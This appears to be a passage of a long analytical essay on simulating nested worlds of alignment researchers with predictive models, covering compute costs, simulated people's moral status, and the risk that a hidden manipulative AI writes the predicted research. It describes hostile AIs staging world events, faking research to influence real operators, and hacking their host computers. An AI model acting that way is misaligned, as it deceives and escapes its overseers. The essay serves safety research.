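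Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a model released in July 2025. This was then the largest training run with a public estimate, though developers may well have passed it since. The team of 10,000 would need about three times as many operations as Grok 4's training run, and the HCH tree about 190 times as many. One world would need 2.6 million times as many, and 111 worlds almost 300 million times as many. Even if today's largest run is ten times the size of Grok 4's, one world would need hundreds of thousands of times as many operations as that larger run.

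Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which matches Carlsmith's figure for one brain. A data centre with a million of these chips, running at full speed, would need about 41,000 years to simulate one world for five years.

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom similarly estimated that simulating the mental history of humankind would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. He assumed that 100 billion people had lived for 50 years each and that simulating a brain takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought a computer with the mass of a planet could run the whole simulation in a tiny fraction of a second. The designers of Earth-scale HCH can't wait for such a computer, because they want the research before anyone builds very powerful AI.

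### Why a prediction may cost much less

A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* objected that simulating a world even once might take an astronomical amount of computation, and that a model would have to run and compare several simulations because any single one is unreliable. The commenter imagined superhuman models more as scientists and futurists who weigh hundreds of theories than as simulators of worlds. Jermyn thought it plausible that models capable of fairly sophisticated simulation, backed by enormous computing resources, would arrive before advanced AI became a serious threat. But he could also agree with much of the commenter's view, since he needed only the right observations.

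A model that predicts only what people write can avoid most of the computation needed to simulate everyone, because it can simulate people far from the writers coarsely, as Hubinger and colleagues expect. Suppose it uses the full 10¹⁵ operations a second for each of the 10,000 researchers, and a millionth of that for everyone else. The other 8.2 billion people together then need as much computation as 8,200 researchers. One world takes about 2.9 × 10²⁷ operations instead of 1.3 × 10³³, and 111 worlds take about 3.2 × 10²⁹, around 640 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

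The model might not need to simulate the brains either. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. If a model with a trillion active parameters wrote down a researcher's thoughts at four tokens a second for eight hours, it would write 115,200 tokens. That would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, almost 400 times fewer than simulating a brain for a day at Carlsmith's figure. All 1.1 billion person-days of the HCH tree would take about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, half the computation used to train Grok 4.

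So a company that can train a large model could also afford to run HCH with ten levels, if a written stream of thought generated with this much compute predicts a researcher's day well enough. That depends on the model's ability, since generating text that merely sounds like a physicist thinking takes as many operations as generating text that contains the physicist's next idea.

Longer predictions may also take less computation than their length suggests. In the discussion of his second post on the subject, Jermyn expected the computation to grow more slowly than the amount of history. A model that works through events step by step needs twice the computation to cover twice the time, but a model that uses shortcuts doesn't have to. For example, a demographer doesn't need to follow each inhabitant to predict a city's population in ten years. Such shortcuts work less well for research, where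 one person's idea can decide what everybody else does for the next five years.

The model can also reuse answers. If the billion bottom nodes of the HCH tree contain only a million different questions, the model has to answer each question only once, and the total computation falls by a factor of almost ten. Most of the remaining computation is then in the 111 million nodes above them. Worlds that start from the same day share their history up to that day, and the model has already learned most of that history in training.

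On the other hand, a model that learned to predict text has also learned to predict spelling, layout and choice of synonyms, and Hubinger and colleagues note that this uses capacity that could go to the research. They don't expect the loss to be large, and a prompt that fixes the report's format and style would reduce it further.

### Computers inside the predicted worlds

These savings mostly disappear when somebody in a predicted world runs a difficult computation. We can predict a city's population without following its inhabitants because much of what they do doesn't affect the total. A well-written program has few steps we could skip, because its programmers would already have used a faster method if they knew one. A model therefore usually has to do the same work to get the correct output.

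Commenters under *Conditioning Generative Models* discussed this using RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes, but if someone did, a laptop could multiply them and check the result almost at once. The commenters were considering an AI that waits for such an event before it turns on people, and one remarked that you can't convincingly fake the AI's access to a supercomputer. The same holds for honest researchers. If the history calls for their supercomputer to factor the number, the model has to either find the primes or produce wrong ones and a history in which nobody who checks them notices the mistake.

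Another commenter suggested that a model that reasons abstractly could avoid this problem by predicting what people would do after the factorisation without producing the primes. But the model would have to apply its abstractions to situations unlike any it had seen, and in ways we would approve of. The commenter thought this might require solving several difficult alignment problems first.

Alignment research uses a lot of computation whose results are hard to guess. Suppose the researchers in each of the 111 worlds train one model as large as Grok 4 and study how it behaves. If the outside model computes the results, the training alone takes 5.6 × 10²⁸ operations, over 200 times as many as the low-compute version of the whole HCH tree. If it guesses them, the researchers are studying an invented model. Bostrom argued that a simulator can usually leave out microscopic details, but that computers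 are an exception. Since people can check a computer's results independently, a simulation might have to represent it down to the individual logic elements. He thought this was no problem for a civilisation to which our computers are negligible, but the alignment researchers in these worlds would want the largest computers they can get.

The ban on large chips in Jermyn's Patient Research means the simulated world would take much less compute to predict, an advantage he didn't claim. But without powerful computers, its researchers have to manage with theory and experiments they can do by hand.

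The most demanding program a predicted world could run is another predicted world. Bostrom compared simulated computers to virtual machines, which are programs that behave like a computer and run on a real one. Virtual machines can run inside one another to any depth, but the real computer at the bottom does the work of all of them. He therefore counted the computing power needed by the "basement-level" simulators as a point against the idea that reality has many levels. Even one civilisation advanced enough to run such simulations might take too much computing power to simulate, and he suggested that its creators might stop the simulation just before the civilisation reached that stage.

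For Earth-scale HCH, we can put this into numbers. If the operators make a separate call for each world, they pay for 111 worlds. Suppose instead that the first world runs the ten second-level worlds on its own computers, and each of these runs ten more. If our computers need *k* operations to imitate one operation of a predicted computer, the total cost in worlds is

1 + 10*k* + 100*k*².

This is again 111 for *k* = 1, but it is 421 for *k* = 2 and 10,101 for *k* = 10. So if the model really carries out the computation, nesting never uses less compute than separate calls, and with even a moderate overhead it uses far more.

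The predicted people also need the hardware. If simulating a person takes one H100, and people in the first world want the results of all 110 worlds below it within one of their years, they need about 550 chips per inhabitant, which leaves their world with very little in common with ours. Predictions that took less compute would reduce the number of chips, but the outer computer would still have to reproduce whatever the inner ones do.

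A model with limited compute for its answer will not do all this computation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might follow the recursion only to a certain depth, or start from some assumption about what the predicted predictors will say. They don't think this is necessarily dangerous, but they worry that nobody knows how the model would choose the assumption. If the designer asks for three levels of recursion, the model might carry out only one and make up the other two.

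### What passes between worlds, and how long it takes

A simulated world returns only a document to the world that consulted it, which is a severe limit when the nodes are small. Suppose a person in HCH spends four hours of her day reading at 250 words a minute. She can read 60,000 words, or 6,000 for each of ten replies. If she is at the top of the ten-level tree, each reply draws on 111,111,111 person-days, so it has to condense about 300,000 years of work into the length of a magazine article.

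A world can absorb much more. It could assign 1,000 people to a reply of several thousand books, and they could write summaries, argue about them and look up details as needed. Leake pointed out that a text file can also contain a program. One node could send software that helps the next node search its results, and each node could improve the software before passing it on. A world could also send experimental data or a trained neural network, which is a long list of numbers, but this only works if the outside model produced the right numbers. A world can't send instruments or experienced colleagues, so it has to explain in writing what a visiting researcher could have shown people in an afternoon.

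The sender's waiting time also matters. In HCH, as Harth noted, time has to stop for a person whenever she consults a subtree. Suppose each prediction runs at the speed of a real person. If everyone asks all ten questions at once, the ten-level tree finishes in ten days. If everyone waits for one reply before asking the next question, only one person works at a time, and the tree takes 3 million years.

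| Tree | All questions at once | One question after another |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten levels, one day per person | 10 days | 3 million years |
| The same, 1,000 times faster | 14 minutes | 3,000 years |
| Three levels, five years per world | 15 years | 555 years |
| The same, 1,000 times faster | 5.5 days | 203 days |

Researchers normally want to see one result before choosing the next question. A tree of people could rarely allow this and still finish in time, whereas a tree of worlds could, provided that anyone can run a world 1,000 times faster than real time. People within each world can also ask each other follow-up questions as often as they like.

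In a nested tree, time keeps passing in the first world while its researchers wait for a reply from the second. Suppose they have five years and set aside two of them for waiting. Their computers must then simulate the second world's five years in two, so the second world runs 2.5 times as fast as the first. If the second world's researchers also set aside two of their five years to wait for a third world, the third must run 6.25 times as fast as the first. Each further level multiplies the speed by 2.5.

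### Researchers who work out that they are simulated

Hubinger and colleagues point out that every simulation has some inaccuracies, so predicted researchers might notice them and correctly conclude that they are in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues don't consider the belief alone a problem, since some people in the real world hold it too. It becomes a problem if the predicted people get direct evidence that real people lack and start acting to influence the world outside.

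A model could prevent this by predicting people who never notice the inconsistencies. Hubinger and colleagues think it could probably do this, since it controls what the predicted people think, but the rest of the prediction might become less accurate. That would be a particular problem for research, because a scientist who overlooks every odd measurement that might reveal the simulation will also overlook some that would have led to a discovery.

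Strange events can also lead people to work out that they are simulated, even in a world with no mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of someone who runs a company by having a language model continue an interview with Bill Gates. After enough questions about the company's daily business, the simulated Gates may realise what his answers are for, and it isn't clear how he would react.

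Another of their examples involves chance. To keep a model from taking account of its own influence, the designer could have people commit to ignoring its output if a random number generator shows a particular number, and then condition on that number. Suppose it comes up once in 1,000 draws in the real world and always in the simulation. A researcher who thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance of being simulated should then raise it to

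0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

In Earth-scale HCH, the researchers would hardly need such clues. They plan to predict worlds of researchers like themselves, so they know that such worlds may exist and what people there are doing. If they count one real world and 111 predicted ones, and can't tell which is theirs, they might put the chance of being in the real one at less than 1%. Researchers in a second-level world who receive a question with a counter attached have even less reason to doubt that they are being predicted. The designer could disguise the question as an ordinary request from a foundation, but would then have to explain where the replies to the researchers' own questions come from.

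People in the smaller designs could also tell that they were simulated. In QACI, the real user gets a file of random text, so a user who opens it and finds a sensible question can tell at once that he is hypothetical. Christiano expected the person in his 2012 proposal to soon notice the simulation, since nobody in the real world has an infinitely powerful computer. Both designs rely on a person who knows about the arrangement and wants it to succeed, whereas an Earth-scale node has billions of people who never agreed to take part. Most of them could do little about it, but the few thousand who write the report can address its readers directly. They might ask for the simulation to continue, or hold back results until they get an answer.

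### Whether the simulated people matter morally

If the model computes people in enough detail, they might have experiences, and then it matters what happens to them. Nobody has to live through the events that would produce a document if the model only predicts what the document would contain. Bostrom's simulation argument assumes that a computer running the right program could be conscious, but not everybody accepts this, and those who do disagree about how much detail it takes.

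The researchers are the simulated people most likely to be conscious. If consciousness depends on how people think, leaving out their cells, as Jermyn was willing to do, wouldn't make them less conscious. Simulating the other 8.2 billion people in each world coarsely would make them too simple to suffer. With 10,000 researchers per world, the whole tree would still contain about 1.1 million people simulated in full detail.

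About 60 million people die each year in the real world. At that rate, if the model computed everyone in detail, more than 30 billion people would die across 111 worlds in five years. There would also be the illness and violence of ordinary life. The operators would then read the reports and stop the worlds. Bostrom speculated that advanced civilisations might ban simulations of their ancestors because of the suffering in them, though he also said it isn't clear that creating a human race is wrong.

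Leake left the matter to the AI. If QACI succeeds in giving it good goals, it will care about what happens inside its own computations as much as about the rest of the world, so it will avoid simulating its users in a harmful way. A purely predictive model has no such goals, so its operators would have to set the limit themselves. They would need to know how detailed the model's representations of people are, and they can't tell that from the documents it returns.

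In discussing his proposal, Christiano wrote that his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change if he found himself in a clearly hypothetical situation. Predicted researchers who discover that they are hypothetical might change their views too, and refuse to create any worlds below their own. The tree would then end at the first level, whatever depth the designer had allowed.

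## Keeping hostile AI out of the simulated worlds

A tree of consultations is useful only if people in the predicted worlds write the reports that come back. In some of those worlds, a hostile AI may write the report and pass it off as human research. The probability of such a manipulative simulation depends on what the designer asks the model to predict. Jermyn and Lucassen both took the danger seriously. It led Jermyn to prefer a world without recursion, but Lucassen leaned towards HCH.

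### How an improbable condition suggests a hostile AI

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to illustrate the problem. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by two exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. A similar ambiguity arises when a model has to predict a full solution to alignment one year from now. Either researchers made far more progress in a year than anybody expected, or an AI that nobody knew about wrote something that looks like a solution. Both explanations are improbable, but the second may be less so.

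Lucassen and Hubinger imagine a hostile AI that has secretly taken over its world. It expects people in other worlds, where it doesn't exist, to predict worlds like its own and copy the alignment research they find there. If it has humans produce fake research for a thousand years, people who copy it may build an AI that the hostile AI designed. The hostile AI gives up little by doing this if it expects to control its own world for much longer than that. Not every hostile AI would care about influencing other worlds, but Hubinger and colleagues think the danger is real as long as some would and the model predicts this.

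A hostile AI that exists only in a model's prediction can still be dangerous, because real people read what it writes. This is true even if the predictive model isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who does his best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. Trusting his advice would be very unwise, even though he is only human. The model can predict such an AI without examples in its training data, as long as it represents one as possible.

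Conditioning reduces the overall danger only if the designer can describe a world that is safer than ours without making it so improbable that the model assigns substantial probability to an AI being behind it. Predictions of the real world's future will tend to contain hostile AI if the real world is likely to produce it. If hostile AI is unlikely, the predictions are probably safe, but we were probably safe anyway.

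### How much improbability a designer can afford

Lucassen and Hubinger call a predicted world natural if it contains no manipulative AI. Let *n* be the chance that a world is natural before the designer adds any condition, and let *c* be the chance that the condition comes about in a natural world.

Take *n* = 0.99, *c* = 0.01 and 10,000 equally likely histories. Of these, 9,900 are natural, and the condition holds in 99 of them. In the other 100, an AI controls events and makes sure that the condition holds. That leaves 199 histories, and humans wrote the report in 99 of them, or just under half. In general, the chance that the report comes from a natural world is

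*nc* / (*nc* + 1 − *n*).

The condition removes most natural worlds but none of the AI's worlds, so it multiplies the odds of an AI by 1/*c*. The formula gives these chances of a natural report:

| Natural chance of the condition | *n* = 0.9 | *n* = 0.99 | *n* = 0.999 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 2 | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 9% | 50% |

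The result rests on three assumptions that matter here:

- The real world is natural. If it isn't, Lucassen and Hubinger reason, we have already lost.
- A manipulative AI can foresee any condition the designer might choose, and can make it come about with a probability of almost 1.
- The AI also knows which text the operators will read, and can manipulate them so effectively that a single manipulative simulation is fatal.

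The formula also counts every natural report as a success, although human researchers can be wrong without any help from an AI.

Hubinger and colleagues likewise mostly assume that reading such an output is always fatal. They considered accepting only proofs that a machine can check, in the hope that no valid proof could do harm. But we don't know how to use machine-checked proofs to verify most of the outputs we want, and a checking system may have weaknesses, especially if a person reads the output.

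A designer can use the formula to decide whether to simulate a plan or carry it out. Let *a* = (1 − *n*)/*n*, the odds of a manipulative AI before any condition. The chance of a natural report is then *c*/(*c* + *a*), which is greater than *c* whenever *c* + *a* is less than 1. With *n* = 0.99, simulating is better for any plan with less than about a 99% chance of working in reality. For example, a plan with a 1% chance in reality has about a 50% chance in a simulation, which helps explain the idea's appeal. If *n* is 0.5 or less, simulating is never better.

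However, a designer whose plan fails in reality may have time to try another, which a manipulative simulation wouldn't allow. Lucassen and Hubinger therefore compare a simulation with the designer's best alternative. If that alternative has odds of success *s*, the designer should never use a condition with a natural chance below *a* × *s*. For *n* = 0.99, this limit is about 1% if the alternative works half the time (odds of 1 to 1) and about 9% if it works 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1). They don't expect anyone to need a condition close to the limit, and think using one would require extraordinary confidence in the forecasts behind it.

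### Choosing the condition at random

In a later comment on Lucassen and Hubinger's post, Jermyn was struck by how much depends on the AI's ability to meet any condition. If the AI has to guess which condition the designer will use, and guesses correctly with probability *q*, the formula becomes *nc*/(*nc* + (1 − *n*)*q*). A small *q* could cancel the effect of a small *c*. Jermyn suggested preparing ten equally good strategies and drawing one at random, so that *q* is at most 0.1. There might be 1,000 weather patterns that would each push the predicted world's politics in a useful direction.

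Lucassen replied with an example. Suppose an event that would help the research has a natural chance of 1/4. If the designer makes it the condition, the odds of a manipulative AI go up by a factor of 4. Now suppose there are four such events, each with a chance of 1/4, and the designer chooses one at random as the condition. The AI guesses correctly a quarter of the time, so the odds of a manipulative AI don't go up. But the events have to be mutually exclusive, and their chances add up to 1, so one of them was going to happen anyway and the designer could have had the same help without a simulation.

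If each of the four events has a chance of only 1/8, the AI still guesses correctly a quarter of the time, and its odds double. They would also double if the designer used the single condition "one of these four events happens", which has a natural chance of 1/2. For any number *k* of mutually exclusive events with chance *c* each, when *q* = 1/*k*, the formula gives the same result as for a single condition with chance *kc*. Events that can happen together don't help either, because the AI could arrange several at once.

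Jermyn accepted this and concluded that designers should use the least specific condition that works. Lucassen agreed but wanted a more rigorous proof before abandoning random choice, which might still have some benefit without a downside in more complicated cases.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a designer deciding how much to ask for could list conditions from most to least probable, measure how much each one improves the output, and stop when the output no longer improves. Asking for better research than the model can produce only makes an AI author more likely.

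### What a ban on simulation suggests

In the comments under *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn and Lucassen discussed what a model would infer from a ban on simulation. Jermyn guessed that such a world would have a powerful religion that distrusts computers. Lucassen thought the most likely history might instead be that a deceptive AI took over a couple of years ago and is sending the world through "a bunch of weird dances" so that we simulate it and copy it into our own world. He wrote that we assume today's world is safe, but that a future that is very improbable given today's world gets more of its probability from other pasts. He wouldn't have been surprised if almost all of those pasts were dangerous.

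Lucassen's worry came from an argument about the Solomonoff prior, an idealised way of assigning probabilities that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. According to this argument, the prior gives too much weight to worlds whose inhabitants want to manipulate whoever uses it. Jermyn didn't see how this applied to a model that learns what to expect from petabytes of data, or why such a model would prefer a short description to something likely given that data. Jermyn also didn't see why an AI that stages strange events should be more probable than humans who happened to do something strange.

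The formula doesn't depend on description length, and it shows that the disagreement is about how likely a manipulative AI is to stage a ban. Suppose a natural world has a 1 in 10,000 chance of banning simulation while still funding alignment research, and that *n* is 0.99. If every manipulative AI would stage such a ban, humans write the research in only 1% of the worlds that meet these conditions. If only one AI in a thousand would do so, humans write it in 91% of them. Lucassen and Hubinger's assumptions correspond to the first figure. An AI would have a reason to stage a ban if it expected people to ask for one, which isn't hard to guess, since a ban came up in the first discussion of the proposal.

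The ban's start date also matters. *n* is the chance that no manipulative AI exists when the predicted history departs from the real one, so an earlier departure makes *n* larger. Jermyn's Patient Research scenario departs in 2000. If the chance that a hidden superintelligence existed then was 1 in a billion, a ban with a natural chance of 1 in 10,000 still gives a 99.999% probability that the authors are human researchers.

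Hubinger and colleagues discuss predictions of the past for this reason, but later training data contradicts the invented events. In their example, a model with data up to 2022 receives reports of a nuclear war in 2020. It might predict what would have followed such a war, or it might infer that the reports are fiction or that deceptive superintelligences manipulated the past. Ending the training data earlier avoids the contradiction but leaves the model with much less to learn from.

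### Worlds with the hardware for recursion

Jermyn objects to allowing recursion because someone could build unsafe AI during the predicted history. If a world has the graphics processors to run HCH, other people there can use them to build it.

Patient Research keeps hostile AI out of the simulated world by limiting the number of transistors on a chip. Intel's 8086 processor, from 1978, had almost three times as many as the limit allows. People who keep to the limit presumably cannot build a hostile AI. They also cannot build a large predictive model, so the simulated researchers cannot run predictions of their own.

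Let *s* now be the chance that nobody in a natural world builds a hostile AI before the report is finished. If the condition concerns only the start of the history, we can include this danger by multiplying the earlier formula by *s*. For a world that continues from today for five years, *s* should be about the same as for the next five real years, because the real world has the hardware too. But we face that risk only once, while the operators of a tree face it again with every world they consult. If each of the 111 worlds in the three-level tree independently has a 1.5% chance of building such an AI, the chance that none of them does is about 19%.

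If each consultation is a separate call to the model, the predicted worlds could keep Jermyn's chip limit and still consult one another, because the computation runs on the operators' computers. But the model's predictions then have to account for how excellent research reached a world without large computers.

Hubinger and colleagues think this problem rules out most schemes that feed the output of one prediction into another. Each reply makes the history more improbable, until the model eventually infers, correctly, that a predictive model like itself wrote the research. They still consider this dangerous, because the predictive model it treats as most likely may not be aligned. The designer could say from the start that a predictive model wrote the research, but would then be describing a world in contact with a very capable AI, which the chip limit was meant to prevent.

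### Splitting the question among several worlds

Lucassen's rule allows simulated research only on sub-questions, so the condition for each world can be less demanding. It would be much less surprising if researchers found a good test for one kind of deception within five years than if they solved all of alignment. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about asking a model how best to condition predictive models. Humans are more likely to make progress on that than to solve alignment, so the model is less likely to predict that an AI produced the answer.

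The formula tells us when it is safer to split a plan. Suppose that the plan needs two independent results, with natural chances *x* and *y*. If the designer asks for both in one world, the chance of a natural report is

*xy* / (*xy* + *a*).

If the designer asks for each in a separate world, both reports have to be natural, and the chance is

*xy* / ((*x* + *a*)(*y* + *a*)).

Multiplying out the second denominator gives *xy* + *a*(*x* + *y* + *a*), so separate worlds are safer when *x* + *y* + *a* is less than 1.

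With *n* = 0.99 and a natural chance of 0.1 for each result, two separate worlds have an 82% chance of success and a joint world has a 50% chance. If the natural chances are 0.9 and 0.1, both arrangements have about a 90% chance, with the joint world very slightly better. Adding a result that was already likely makes the joint world only a little less probable, whereas adding a second world brings another risk of meeting an AI. These percentages come from putting invented inputs into the formula. Lucassen and Hubinger list whether anyone can safely test a real model for its *n* as an open question.

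The same arithmetic is discouraging for an Earth-scale tree. Take 111 independent worlds, each with *n* = 0.99 and a mild condition that has a natural chance of 0.5. Each world has a 98% chance of being natural, but the chance that all of them are is about 0.98^111, or 11%. If a single world had to meet all 111 conditions, their combined natural chance would be only about 4 × 10⁻³⁴. Splitting the question therefore helps, but not enough to make a tree of this size safe. Even without any conditions, the chance that all 111 worlds are natural would be only 0.99^111, or 33%. For a smaller tree of nine worlds with the same mild conditions, it would be 84%.

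A single world would be as risky as this tree if its condition had a natural chance of about 1 in 800. If a designer can think of a more probable condition under which one world does all the research, that world is the safer choice, provided it doesn't have to run long enough for somebody to build a hostile AI. To raise the tree's chance to 90%, the designer would need a model that gives a manipulative AI a prior probability of at most about 1 in 2,100.

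The problem is worse because eleven of the 111 worlds receive answers to their sub-questions from other worlds, and the model has to account for those answers. If this lowers the chance of those eleven worlds' conditions arising naturally from 0.5 to 0.05, the chance that all 111 worlds are natural falls from 11% to about 2%.

However, the assumption that one bad output is fatal may be too pessimistic for the lower levels. The people who first read a report from the third level are predicted researchers, who have years to examine it. Suppose they and the researchers in the top world catch 90% of manipulative reports and discard them without harm. Only the report from the top world then reaches the operators without such a check, and the chance that everything goes well rises from 11% to about 79%. But an AI clever enough to stage a whole world's history might get more than 10% of its manipulative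 reports past them, and a report that deceives researchers at the second level could lead them to argue sincerely for its conclusions.

### Whether the risks are independent

Hubinger and colleagues point out that if each world carries a separate risk, as assumed so far, a designer can run only about 1/*p* predictions before expecting to meet a deceptive AI, where *p* is the probability that each prediction contains one. With the figures above, *p* is about 2%, so the limit is around 50 worlds.

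But the operators don't know what the model believes, so the risks are correlated from their point of view. If the model is certain either way about whether a manipulative AI exists, and the operators are 99% confident that it believes there is none, they can be 99% confident that all 111 worlds are natural. If the model is instead certain that such an AI exists, all 111 are manipulative, but even one manipulative world would have been fatal.

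Usually the model will be somewhat uncertain too. Suppose the operators think there is a 90% chance that the model's *n* is 0.9999 and a 10% chance that it is about 0.90. The average is still 0.99. In the first case, there is a 98% chance that all 111 worlds with their mild conditions are natural. In the second, at least one almost certainly isn't. The overall chance that all of them are natural is 88%, compared with 11% if the risks were independent and had the same average.

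Lucassen and Hubinger consider this correlation very helpful, but they note that a manipulative AI could weaken it. The model's data about the world comes only from the internet, where the AI could hide every trace of itself. This wouldn't change the average probability the model assigns to such an AI, but it would make the model less certain whether one exists, so its predictions would vary more from one world to the next. The designer can try to keep the risks correlated by giving the worlds similar conditions, though this is harder in a tree where the researchers choose their own sub-questions.

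Hubinger and colleagues also consider running several similar predictions and taking a majority vote. The human outputs would then outvote a few manipulative ones, provided the manipulative ones do no damage before the vote. They might do damage earlier if, for example, the model predicts that the AI would try to hack the computers it is running on.

### Events that make AI less likely

A designer can describe an event that sets AI research back instead of forbidding it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a breakdown in international relations that damages supply chains, a large rise in the price of computing power, a catastrophic solar flare, or an "AI winter", a period in which interest and funding collapse. Their most extreme example is a nuclear war that sets civilisation back a long way but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue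 their work. The events don't have to be desirable, as long as they slow AI down and aren't too improbable.

Whether conditioning on such an event makes a prediction safer depends on how long the prediction has to run. If the chance that somebody builds a hostile AI is 0.1% in the first year and rises by 0.1 percentage points each year, the total is 1.5% over five years and 37% over thirty. With *n* = 0.99, an unconditioned thirty-year prediction is safe only 62% of the time. Conditioning on a disaster at the chip factories that has a natural chance of 5% and reduces the thirty-year risk to 2% raises that to 82%. For a five-year prediction, conditioning on the same disaster would lower safety from about 98% to at most 83%.

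Conditioning on a nuclear war with a natural chance of 0.5% would be worse than not conditioning at all, even for the thirty-year prediction. The chance of a natural world would be only 33%, however well the war prevented later AI research. Hubinger and colleagues describe this limit as a floor, because conditioning on a future event cannot make a manipulative AI less likely than the model's estimate that one exists today. An AI that already exists could fake the event.

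The model's own estimates set this floor, and they may differ from the designer's. A model that predicts international politics better than we do might assign nuclear war a much lower probability, so a condition that looks safe to us could be dangerous. For predictions of the future, the designer should be able to reduce this risk by asking the model for its probabilities beforehand.

Jermyn suggested a milder event, in which the United States bans the export of designs for machine-learning chips. The country has a history of misguided protectionist policies, he argued, so the ban wouldn't be very surprising, and it would set chip production back a few years while new factories were built. The designer could use those years for stranger changes, such as the rise of a religion that sees dignity only in the fruits of human work. Jermyn stressed that the chip shortage has to come first, because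 if society changes in several unlikely ways while people can still build advanced AI, the most likely explanation is that an AI caused the changes.

Short predictions limit the danger without any such event. At the rates above, six separate five-year worlds together have about a 9% chance of building a hostile AI, compared with 37% for one thirty-year world. This is probably the best argument for sub-questions, although six separate groups with five years each may not achieve what one group could in thirty.

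Hubinger and colleagues also discuss making it more likely that any AI in the predicted world is aligned. The designer could specify that all the major laboratories in that world build their systems by whatever method seems safest. As a main strategy, this requires the designer to know a method that works, and it might then be simpler to use that method directly. But it has little downside as a precaution, and Hubinger and colleagues think it could be especially useful in recursive cases, where a model predicts another predictor, which predicts a third, and so on until the last predicts an AI agent.

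### How much text AI already writes

In 2022, Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 continue an article on the future of AI, and the continuation ended with the sentence "This article was written by an AI writer." They found this very concerning, although they noted that fine-tuning might have made the model more inclined to describe itself as an AI. They expected the problem to grow because AI would write more of the text on the internet and, as it improved, become a more plausible author of good work.

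In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. They analysed 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and 2026 and corrected for the errors of their AI-text detectors. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It is 11.6% on the sites that other important sites link to most, and highest, at 27.5%, on the least connected sites.

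AI assistance is even more common in research papers. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) estimates that around 10% of papers showed signs of it in 2024. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates 54% for astronomy in 2025 and 87% for the first half of 2026. It also cites a figure of 89% for biomedicine in late 2025. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) examined the full texts of open-access papers in that field. These studies count words that language models tend to overuse, and they differ in method and field, so their figures don't form a single trend. They also measure assistance rather than authorship, and almost all the astronomers who declared their use of AI said they used it for grammar, clarity or other language editing.

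These figures affect the probability the model initially gives to AI authorship, before it takes the quality of the report into account. Suppose AI is twice as likely as a human to produce a report as good as the one the designer wants. If the model starts with a 10% chance that AI is the author, the quality of the report raises this to 18%. If it starts at 25%, it ends up at 40%. The figures don't measure 1 − *n*, because an astronomer's use of a chatbot to correct her English is hardly evidence of a superintelligence that stages world events. An AI author needn't be hostile, but the designer asked for human research because nobody knows how far to trust AI research.

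The growth of AI text also makes it harder to train a model that predicts only human authors. Hubinger and colleagues discuss removing all AI output from the training data so that the model might learn never to predict any. They warn that this could fail if even a little gets through. Visokay and colleagues found that one detector, Binoculars, caught only about 15% of the AI text in languages other than English. A designer could instead use only text from before 2022, which is almost entirely human, but the model would then know nothing about recent research. Hubinger and colleagues add that even a perfect filter might not be enough, because a malign superintelligence could manipulate people into writing what it wants.

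## Does research divide into sub-questions? The experiments

Nobody has built Earth-scale HCH, so nobody knows whether worlds of researchers could solve alignment by sending each other questions. The proposal's main assumption is that a group can split a hard problem into parts, solve them separately and combine the results. Researchers have tested this assumption on a much smaller scale, with people between 2018 and 2020 and more recently with language models.

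### People who see only part of a problem

Ought calls dividing research into sub-questions factored cognition. It wanted to know when a group can do complex intellectual work if each member has very little context. Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) reports only informal trials, with a single user, of Ought's web app for recursive question-answering, Mosaic. Someone who writes both the questions and the answers knows the whole problem, so these trials couldn't show how well isolated workers would do. Ought therefore planned to have about five people divide a problem in isolation, and to compare this with one person doing the entire breakdown.

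According to its *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), Ought had also started a second app, Relay, which doesn't force people into a tree of questions and answers. Ought wanted to see what strategies people would come up with themselves.

In one such experiment, *Solving math problems by relay*, participants took ten-minute turns. Some steps were easy to hand over. A participant recalls that one problem about prime numbers needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could program in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. But the groups didn't find the problems easy to solve. An organiser thought this didn't show much, since the difficulty might have come from the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software.

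In January 2020, Ought reported an experiment on a narrower task, evaluating an argument in parts. Its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was valid. Their judgments were enough to tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, because participants noticed implausible steps in the arguments for false claims. However, they disagreed a lot about individual steps, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with one to five steps. If participants wrongly reject 10% of valid steps, for example, a valid argument with five steps is accepted only 59% of the time.

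It is unclear how much these results count against HCH. Ought chose difficult goals, such as having people who had not read a textbook solve its hardest exercise, because success would have supported a case for safety. A few people with limited time may fail at this even if a much larger tree would succeed. But if HCH needs a tree too large to staff, experiments with people can give it little support either.

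### Book summaries and the quantity that shrinks

OpenAI chose a task that is much easier to divide. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise a book in sections, then summarise the summaries, and so on until one short text was left. Suppose a novel has 100,000 words and each summary is a tenth as long as its source. The model divides the book into 100 passages of 1,000 words and summarises each in 100 words. The resulting 10,000 words make ten new passages, whose summaries come to 1,000 words, and one last call reduces these to 100 words, for a total of 111 calls.

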